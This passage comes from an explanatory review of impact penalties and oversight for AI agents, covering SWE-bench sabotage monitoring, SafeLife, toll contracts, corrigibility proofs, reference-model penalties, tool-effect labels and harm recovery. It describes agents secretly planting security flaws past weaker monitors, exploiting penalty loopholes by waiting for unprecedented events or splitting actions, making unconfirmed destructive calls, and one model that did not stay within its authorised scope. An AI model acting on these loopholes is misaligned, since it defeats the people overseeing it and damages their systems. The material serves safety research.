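where qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for action a. The system then observes a loss ℓₜ, from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst, and updates the strength:

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, an action with a loss of 1 raises β by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, so β holds steady when one action in 20 does harm.

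Adding up all the updates gives the average loss so far:

average loss = α + (βₜ₊₁ − β₀) / (η(t + 1))

The average can stay well above α only if β keeps climbing, and β can't climb for ever. Beyond some strength β̄ the agent always takes the baseline action, which does no harm, so β falls again. If β starts no higher than β̄ + η, it never exceeds that value, and so

average loss ≤ α + ((β̄ − β₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

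If β̄ is 3, β starts at 0 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 0.11 after 100 decisions and 0.011 after 1,000. Starting β at β̄ instead cuts the term to 0.01 after 100 decisions, which is a reason to start with a strong penalty here too.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. But it assumes that the baseline action never does harm and that the overseers' scores for every other action differ at least slightly from their scores for the baseline. If every overseer scores a harmful action the same as the baseline, no β can stop it. The guarantee also assumes that the system receives the true loss after each decision. Delays and random errors only slow the convergence, but a consistent error can shift the long-run rate of harm by up to the size of the error.

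Defining the loss also requires a list of bad effects, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. If the loss doesn't include poisoning a pond, β keeps falling while the agent poisons the pond. The guarantee limits a rate, so one catastrophe counts for no more than one faulty piece of code. According to the paper, the method is less suited to very rare disasters.

The main experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. For each problem, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. On average, half of the most thorough patches came from an agent secretly instructed to insert a security flaw. The least thorough patch served as the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the patches after seeing four random files from the project.

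| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the target, as the theory predicts, but the gain in useful work was small. At the 5% target, the system solved 43 problems to the baseline's 36, and it accepted 15 flawed patches to get those seven extra solutions. The main comparison also leaves out the simple rule of always taking the middle patch, which never had a planted flaw.

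The case for continual adjustment is stronger when conditions change. In another run, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% and later fell back. With a 5% target, the rate of flawed patches during the high-sabotage period was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a self-adjusting majority-vote rule. The method also worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, where the rate for the same target was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten.

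A further experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or killing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five Haiku overseers each watched for one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty. The loss was the number of violations an action involved minus the fewest that any available action would involve. In one game, a 10% target cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the reward fell only from 54 to 49. In another, the rate fell from 30% to 8.2% and the reward from 435 to 332. Sonnet 4.5 also judged which actions were violations, using 13 listed categories, so the experiment provides little evidence about harms outside the list.

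The paper also compared its method with an attainable utility penalty of fixed strength, on a grid where wildlife was plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. When both agents did harm on about 22.5% of steps, the adjusting agent scored 70 points and the fixed one 62. In sample runs of 70 steps, the fixed agent once stood still for 33 steps in winter, while the adjusting agent kept exploring. But the adjusting agent spread its harm more evenly across the seasons without reducing the total. It harmed 61 animals in summer and 55 in winter (116 in total), compared with 88 and 19 (107 in total) for the fixed agent.

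### What SafeLife measures

SWE-bench tests whether a system can catch a predefined kind of harm. We can test whether a penalty prevents harms that the agent's designer left out only if those harms are missing from everything the agent learns from. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a set of environments built for this purpose.

SafeLife is played on a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three, and all other cells stay the same. Under these rules, a small disturbance can spread far. The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing living cells. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds in a blue goal area, 1 for each unwanted red cell it removes, and 1 for reaching the exit.

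Green patterns often lie next to or among the cells the agent has to change. They break easily but don't affect the reward, and the test measures how many of them the agent disturbs. They have to be neutral because an agent that lost points for damaging green cells would learn to avoid those cells, and the test wouldn't measure how it handles harms its designer forgot. For the same reason, Wainwright and Eckersley rule out training penalties that single out green cells, and use their side-effect score only for testing.

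The score uses the inaction baseline. At the end of an episode, a simulation runs the starting grid forward for the same length of time without the agent. Some levels contain *spawners*, which create yellow cells at random, so a single comparison state would differ from the actual one by chance. The test therefore averages each cell over 1,000 successive states, both with and without the agent. It compares the averages using the *earth mover's distance*, the least effort needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell by one square adds 0.20 to the distance, moving it by five adds 0.76, and removing it adds 1.

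Averaging before comparing keeps random changes from adding up, much as in Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of forecasts. The inaction baseline tends to encourage offsetting, but this does little harm here. The green patterns aren't part of the task, so an agent that repairs one has done what a designer would want.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state, and tested them on 100 fixed levels of each type. The side effect and performance figures here are fractions of the maximum possible. When the agents had to create patterns on a grid without spawners, a penalty strength of 1 cut the damage to green patterns from 0.35 to 0.21 and task performance from 0.48 to 0.42. At a strength of 1.5, performance fell to 0.26. On levels with spawners where the agents had to remove patterns, a strength of 0.5 raised the disturbance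 to yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agents destroyed new yellow cells to bring back the starting state. The same kind of interference occurred on a smaller scale in the sushi grid.

In another set of levels, the agents only had to reach the exit, past yellow patterns that would regrow and green ones that wouldn't. Without a penalty, they reached it 64% of the time. With a penalty strength of only 0.1, they reached it 6.7% of the time and did no less damage to the green patterns.

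### Attainable utility in SafeLife

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The random goals that worked in the small gridworlds gave every state its own reward, but SafeLife has billions of states, too many for an agent to learn to pursue such a goal. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, learned to reduce each view of the grid to a single number. That number became the reward for the one auxiliary goal.

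The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could do at this goal from different situations. It then trained on the task with the penalty for the last 3.9 million steps, while the penalty's strength rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This is the reverse of starting with a strong penalty and weakening it. An agent that is penalized heavily before it has learned the task tends to end up doing nothing, and a weak early penalty is acceptable in a simulator because the agent's mistakes there hurt nobody.

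The table compares the results with those of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Remove patterns | about equal | about 75% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

Turner and colleagues suggest the penalty may have helped the agents learn, which would explain the higher rewards. The simple starting-state penalty reduced side effects more on two of the three tasks without spawners, but agents trained with it earned less reward on every task, and usually none when there were spawners.

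The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In a separate run on the easiest creation task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, rather than 28%. The main comparison also scored the agents on the eight levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, side effects rose, but the unpenalised agent still caused more. A strength of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher strengths it stopped moving.

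Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty works by sampling many possible goals. They also tried a goal that applied a random formula directly to the image. It cut side effects by 48% on the levels with spawners but only slightly on the other tasks, so part of the method's success may depend on what the autoencoder picked out. They warn developers not to rely blindly on a penalty, even a well-tested one.

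There doesn't seem to be a later published test of attainable utility in SafeLife. Newer work on related penalties uses other tests, such as the code and text games above or the HIV data in Li and colleagues' 2026 study. The SafeLife results come from small networks trained in 2019 and 2020, so they may not carry over to larger ones.

### A test plan

SafeLife combines several faults in one score, so a designer can't tell from a poor result what to repair. To find out, the designer needs a separate environment for each fault.

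| Fault | Environment | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | A person eats sushi from a passing belt | The agent takes the sushi away |
| Offsetting | One task is to rescue a vase from a belt, and another is to leave through a door that lets in wind | The agent puts the vase back or leaves the door open |
| Delayed effects | A shortcut starts a leak that does damage after 1, 10 or 100 steps | The agent avoids the shortcut only when the delay is short |
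| Insensitivity to magnitude | A recipe needs 1, 4 or 10 eggs, and a vase stands on the shortest path | The agent spares the vase only when the recipe needs few eggs |
| Needless inaction | Every move disturbs things that fluctuate harmlessly anyway | No strength lets the agent finish the task and avoid real damage |

The offsetting test needs both tasks, because an agent that never undoes anything passes the vase task, and one that undoes everything passes the door task. Some delays should be longer than the agent's inaction rollouts. For the magnitude test, the score has to measure the size of the damage as well as how often it happens. Li and colleagues, for example, report a *harm value*, the amount that people lose, alongside the harm rate.

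Every test should also include an agent with no penalty, to show which faults the penalty causes, and an agent that does nothing, to check that doing nothing doesn't earn the best score.

The designer should choose the strength on some environments and measure the results on others. Turner and colleagues similarly tuned their settings on one SafeLife task and kept them for the other three. Picking the best strength separately for each test would hide the most practical problem, that perhaps no single strength passes them all. The final environments should resemble the place where the agent will work. For a trading agent, Lindner and colleagues suggest replaying historical market data and then trying deliberately extreme inputs. Even if a capable agent passes every test, it may have satisfied the measures while defeating their purpose.

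The last step is to run the tests again with the outcomes divided differently. The environment, the task reward and the available actions stay the same, and the designer changes only the description of outcomes used to calculate the penalty. The designer can merge states that differ in trivial ways, split others more finely, or record wreckage in more detail. An agent that learns by trial and error needs several training runs under each description, since its choices also vary by chance.

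A new description can change the overall size of the penalty as well as the ranking of the outcomes. Suppose a SafeLife agent can reach its goal by destroying a green pattern of 12 cells or by taking a detour that lowers its score by 6 points. If the penalty is β per destroyed cell, the agent takes the detour when β is above 0.5. If the penalty is β per destroyed pattern, it takes the detour when β is above 6. At β = 1 the agent's choice therefore depends on the description, but multiplying β by 12 in the per-pattern penalty removes the difference.

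Suppose the detour is closed, and the agent must destroy either the pattern of 12 cells or two patterns of 4 cells each. If the penalty counts cells, it is 12β for the large pattern and 8β for the two small ones, so the agent destroys the small ones. If it counts patterns, the penalties are β and 2β, so the agent destroys the large one. No change in β makes the agent choose the same way under both descriptions, just as none could settle the choice between the vase and the file. The designer should therefore repeat each test with the strength rescaled. If the agent's choice still depends on the description, somebody has to decide which damage is worse.

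## Applying the choices to language-model agents that use tools

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free disk space on a server. The agent is a language model with *tools*, which are programs it can call to delete files, run database commands or send email. The disk has 20 GB left, and the log files grow by 2 GB an hour. The agent finds 60 GB of temporary files, which other programs will recreate when they need them. It also finds a 150 GB dump (a saved copy of a database) containing last year's orders, and it doesn't know whether anyone has another copy.

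Doing nothing here means not calling any tool, but the logs keep growing, and after ten hours the disk is full and the company can't record new orders. The inaction baseline includes this failure, so a measure that counts all changes penalizes the agent for preventing it. The stepwise baseline avoids most of that penalty, since little happens in a single step, but it brings back the problem of the open front door. If the agent stops the database to compress its files, the database stays stopped by default, so the agent has no reason to restart it. The company could instead compare the agent with the administrator who would otherwise have seen the warning and cleaned up by hand. That is probably the comparison the company cares about, but somebody then has to guess what the administrator would have deleted.

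The penalty also depends on what the company records. If the temporary data consists of 40,000 small files, counting missing files gives 40,000 for clearing them and 1 for deleting the dump. Counting missing gigabytes gives 60 for the temporary files and 150 for the dump. Counting services that have stopped working gives zero for both at first, and the loss of the dump is counted only if somebody later needs last year's orders.

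Some effects are also harder to undo than they look. The agent can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, but it can't make people forget an email they have read. If it opens a private folder to everyone and closes it again a second later, a record of the folder's settings will show no change, but anyone who copied the contents in that second still has them.

### Agreeing on a default in advance

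The company could settle these questions in a contract before the agent starts. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a form of insurance in which software between the agent and its tools calculates a *toll* for each action before the agent takes it. If the agent can't afford the toll, the software blocks the action, replaces it with a safer one, or asks a human.

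Only *side-effect-bearing* actions have a toll. An action is side-effect-bearing if it meets two conditions:

- compared with a no-op, it changes what is likely to happen to at least one external component that the contract lists;
- the agent can't reverse the change alone, freely and at once, within time and cost limits set in the contract.

Chen's examples of external components include financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, security permissions and production systems. The toll does not apply to the agent's private reasoning.

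The size of the toll depends on a different comparison. For each action, the contract names a *safe default*, the least committing action that serves the same intention. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is logging a proposal to delete it. The toll for action a is

c(a) = ρ(loss after a) − ρ(loss after the safe default)

Both losses assume the agent follows the same policy afterwards. The function ρ turns an uncertain loss into one number and can give extra weight to bad outcomes. One version Chen uses is ρ(L) = (1/θ) · ln E[exp(θL)], where a larger θ means more caution.

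Suppose there is a 1% chance that the dump is the only copy, in which case deleting it would cost the company 100 units of money, and that logging a proposal costs nothing. The average loss from deleting the dump is 1, but at θ = 0.05 the toll is about 18. An agent with a budget of 30 could delete one such file but not two. If the disk is about to fill up, however, waiting for approval might cost the company 40 units in missed orders. The toll for deleting the dump is then negative. Chen's scheme treats negative tolls as zero, so the agent can prevent the failure without using any of its budget.

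The software has to estimate each toll, and it deducts a cautious upper estimate from the budget. Chen shows that if, for example, there is a 95% chance that none of these estimates is below the true toll, there is at least a 95% chance that the true tolls add up to no more than the budget.

The scheme also keeps the agent from lowering its total toll by splitting a large action into small ones. Suppose the total toll for deleting E gigabytes is E²/100. The toll for deleting 100 GB at once is 100. If the agent deletes it in ten equal batches, the tolls are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also add up to 100. But this works only within an *underwriting boundary*, a unit such as one legal entity over one period. If the contract treats two subsidiaries separately and the agent deletes 50 GB from each, the total is 25 + 25 = 50. This is another case of partition dependence, here affecting a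 monetary charge. Chen acknowledges the gap and leaves it to whoever draws the boundaries.

The parties therefore agree on both the baseline and the partition of outcomes. This makes the choices explicit, though still not neutral, and the agent's operator can't switch to a more convenient default after seeing the penalty.

Effects outside the contract's list remain a problem. If the list omits temporary folders, an agent could delete the only copy of an intern's simulation results from one without penalty. Even for listed components, the penalty covers only losses that somebody has included in the calculation. The reversibility test leaves another gap because it depends on what the agent can undo. An agent that moved everyone's documents into a folder only it could open might incur no penalty, since it could move them back at any time.

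The paper is theoretical, with proof sketches but no experimental results. Chen leaves the experiments to a companion paper and doesn't claim that tolls make an agent safer overall. For example, an agent that has no way to do its task with a lower toll may refuse to do it.

### Attainable utility based on beliefs

The server agent can't see everything that matters, such as whether a second copy of the dump exists. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts attainable utility to this situation. (A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or switch it off.) The penalty is

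(1/k) · Σᵢ | E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ] |

Here b is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the possible states before it acts, and b′ is the set it assigns after it has acted and a human has replied. Each of the k auxiliary functions uᵢ scores a state between 0 and 1. Suppose one function records whether the off switch works and another whether the company can still look up last year's orders. If the agent deletes the dump while 90% sure that another copy exists, the expected score for the orders falls from 1 to 0.9. The switch is unaffected, so the penalty, which is the average change across the two functions, is 0.05.

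The baseline is a symbolic no-op that leaves the world as it is. The agent can't choose this action, which is used only for comparison. On a real server, the logs grow even when the agent does nothing, so a function that scored free space would count their growth as the agent's impact. This is in effect a starting-state baseline that is reset to the current state at every step, and it could give the agent a reason to stop the program that writes the logs.

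Low impact is one of five goals that Nayebi ranks by importance. The agent should above all wait for human approval, then keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid impact and, last, do its task. Each goal has a weight large enough to outweigh those below it. For impact, the condition is

α₄ > (2B / |c|) · α₅

where α₄ and α₅ are the weights of low impact and the task, B is the largest possible size of the task score, and c is the nonzero impact score closest to zero. If B is 10 and c is −0.01, low impact must have more than 2,000 times the weight of the task. Any impact that the measure can detect then outweighs the whole task. The server agent would propose whichever deletion had the least measured impact, however little space it freed. This makes the choice of auxiliary functions very important, and the proofs leave it open.

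Nayebi proves that, in a one-step game, an agent with these weights waits for approval, keeps the switch usable and tells the truth. The part of the proof about impact also assumes that the agent can always find a truthful message that brings the penalty to zero. That seems doubtful when the human approves a deletion, because the deletion changes the server no matter what the agent wrote.

Further results cover agents that have learned their goals imperfectly. In the one-step game, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. Over many steps, the proof works only if later rewards count for little. Unless rewards are limited in some other way, the discount factor must be below 1/3 at best, and below about 0.005 in the example with c = −0.01, whereas Turner and colleagues used 0.996 in their grid experiments. The designer can instead *clip*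 rewards (cap their size). To prove that the agent benefits people, Nayebi also assumes a vigilant human who switches it off whenever its action looks worse than a shutdown.

These results are theorems, and Nayebi lists scaling the impact measure to agents that use tools for hours as future work.

### Staying close to a reference model

Many language models have already been trained with a penalty for departing from a baseline policy, the *reference model*, which is an earlier version that had only learned to predict text. This penalty needs no list of outcomes, but it measures how unusual an action is rather than what the action does. An oddly worded status report could get a larger penalty than a routine-looking command that deletes the dump.

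*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best policy under this penalty:

π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β)

Here π₀(a) is the probability of action a under the reference model, R(a) is its reward, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose the reference model clears the temporary files with probability 0.999, for a reward of 6, and deletes the dump with probability 0.001, for a reward of 15. The trained agent then deletes the dump about 0.6% of the time at β = 5 and about 89% of the time at β = 1. As with the trusted driver's turn into oncoming traffic, the deletion is ruled out however large the reward only if the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero.

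*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* explains why a learned reference model can't be expected to give that zero. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell consider a model that predicts a trusted person's actions by weighing every hypothesis that fits the data. Suppose it was trained on years of careful administrators' actions, but in those years the disk never passed 99% on a public holiday. One hypothesis is that administrators would be just as careful on such a day. Another is that they would do whatever frees the most space. Both fit the data equally well, and the second takes only slightly more code to write down, so the model must give it some probability.

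If that probability is one in a million, an agent that turns greedy on that day incurs a total penalty of at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, over the rest of its lifetime. A long enough stream of rewards will exceed that total. To exploit this, the agent only has to wait for a simple event that has never happened before.

More data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training. The proof applies to an ideal predictor, not to any real model. However, they also trained the language model Mixtral with such a penalty, and they describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

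They propose a reference model that triggers a request for help when its prediction of what the trusted person would do is uncertain, much as a delegating agent hands over an action. They call the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The exact form of this method requires too much computation, and they had no way to test it.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reduces the need for a reference model by training the model that scores the agent's answers to err on the low side. With these scores, training worked better without the penalty than with it, whereas ordinary scores still needed the penalty. The result doesn't address the argument by Cohen and colleagues, which concerns agents with a flawed reward. In the server example, the pessimistic reward model would have to give deleting the dump a low score even if nobody had thought about dumps.

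### Whether agents know what their tools do

An agent can ask before doing something irreversible only if it recognises what is irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested this in EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars and similar work. They gave every tool one of four declared effects:

- a *pure* tool only computes something;
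- a *read* tool looks at data without changing it;
- a *write* tool makes a change that somebody can correct later;
- a *destructive* tool makes a change that nobody can take back.

Sending an email is destructive because people read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. By the same reasoning, making a private folder public should count as destructive if somebody could copy the contents before the agent makes it private again.

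A program replays the agent's tool calls and checks whether the user confirmed each destructive one. It also fails the agent for changing anything outside the goal, so the declared data serve as the partition of outcomes. Before training, the small language model Qwen3-4B changed unrelated items in 10% of 498 office tasks and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. Training on correct examples raised its success rate from 53% to 99% and nearly eliminated unconfirmed destructive calls.

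Kovalenko and Redchych tested the trained model in a simulated online shop, with 547 tasks and 17 tools that never appeared in training. It again solved more tasks than the original, but it asked less reliably before destructive calls.

| Training | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.4% | 7 |
| Correct examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| Correct examples, with effects written into the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
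| Correct examples, including some that decline when no tool fits | 73.9% | 64 |
| Correct examples, then pairs of good and bad actions | 67.1% | 5 |

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had linked asking to the names of the office tools. For the version with effects in the descriptions, they also renamed tools in a third of the office examples to weaken this link, but the drop from 24 to 19 wasn't statistically significant. The model trained on pairs of good and bad actions made the fewest unconfirmed calls but also solved the fewest tasks in the table.

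Three other small models showed the same pattern, making 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed calls before training and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. Their low starting numbers are weak evidence of caution, because these models solved at most 14% of the shop tasks and seldom got far enough to buy anything. The original Qwen3-4B is better evidence, since it solved most tasks and still usually asked for confirmation. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies use for difficult work. But the results give a reason to test the server agent with the server's own tools, even if it has learned to ask before deleting a calendar entry.

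### Authorised scope and written guidance

The company could also limit the agent to an *authorised scope*, a list of permitted actions such as deleting files in the temporary folder. Software outside the model can block everything else. Kovalenko and Redchych mention Progent, a policy language for limiting each tool call to the privileges it needs.

A scope rule protects the dump however much space deleting it would free, while a penalty protects it only if the penalty outweighs the reward for freeing that space. The rule also covers harms outside the permitted area that nobody has thought of. It offers no protection inside that area, so the agent may delete the intern's results, whereas a penalty for deleting files nobody can recreate would at least count the loss. The rule depends on how the company describes the area. If a temporary folder contains a link to the main database folder,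 a command that follows the link can delete files outside the area through a path inside it.

Written guidance is more flexible. An instruction such as "ask before doing anything irreversible" applies to the intern's results without mentioning them, if the agent notices what they are. But the agent has to interpret the instruction and then follow it. In EffectWorld, the untrained Qwen3-4B had written instructions to confirm irreversible actions but still made the 94 unconfirmed calls.

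Developers can give agents some of this information through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. It lets a tool's provider label the tool as read-only or destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych note that the specification describes these labels as advisory hints that developers should not rely on for security decisions. They also cite a census of 98,291 tools that found the labels were common but too coarse to show what a call does. A single "destructive" label covers both clearing the temporary files and deleting the dump.

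Larger models can have trouble with scope too. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. For the server, it therefore seems safer to enforce the scope outside the model and use a penalty or written guidance to influence what the agent does within it.

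### Repairing the damage

If the agent deletes the wrong file anyway, somebody has to repair the damage. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied how well agents can do this. They first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices, then used the answers to draw up eight criteria, including speed, focus, chance of success and avoiding new harms. Next, they collected 1,130 comparisons of written plans from 230 people. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones, although the weight they gave most criteria changed with the situation. In cases about mental health support, for example, they cared more about communication and consulting the user.

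The researchers used these comparisons to train a small *reward model* that predicts which plan people would prefer. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated Ubuntu computer where an agent has already done harm. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of employees' private data in a public chat channel. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had either 15 or 50 steps to repair the harm. In one version, it started work immediately. In two others, it first wrote ten plans, and either the reward model or GPT-4.1, using the list of criteria, chose one.

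Human judges compared the complete attempts. On a scale like the one for chess ratings, the version with the reward model scored 120 points above the plain agent, and the version with GPT-4.1 scored 75 points above it. At those scores, people would prefer the reward model's version to the plain agent about 67% of the time, and GPT-4.1's version about 61% of the time. The advantage was largest with only 15 steps. These figures don't show how often any version fully repaired the harm. The tests also began after somebody had detected the harm, and detection may be the hardest part if nobody looks for the deleted dump until the end of the year.

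An agent also needs a baseline for recovery, because it has to decide which safe state to aim for. After deleting the dump, it could restore last month's backup, rebuild the orders from invoices, or stop everything and call the administrator. People may not agree on which is best. When two people independently judged each of 130 pairs of plans, agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what people value, though unclear instructions or hurried answers could also have lowered the figure.

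The stepwise baseline would discourage much of this work, for the same reason it gives an agent no incentive to close the front door. A company that uses this baseline should exempt approved repairs from the penalty. The exemption helps only when a repair is possible. In the chat example, the agent can delete the message and correct the permissions, but it can't take the data back from anyone who has already copied it.
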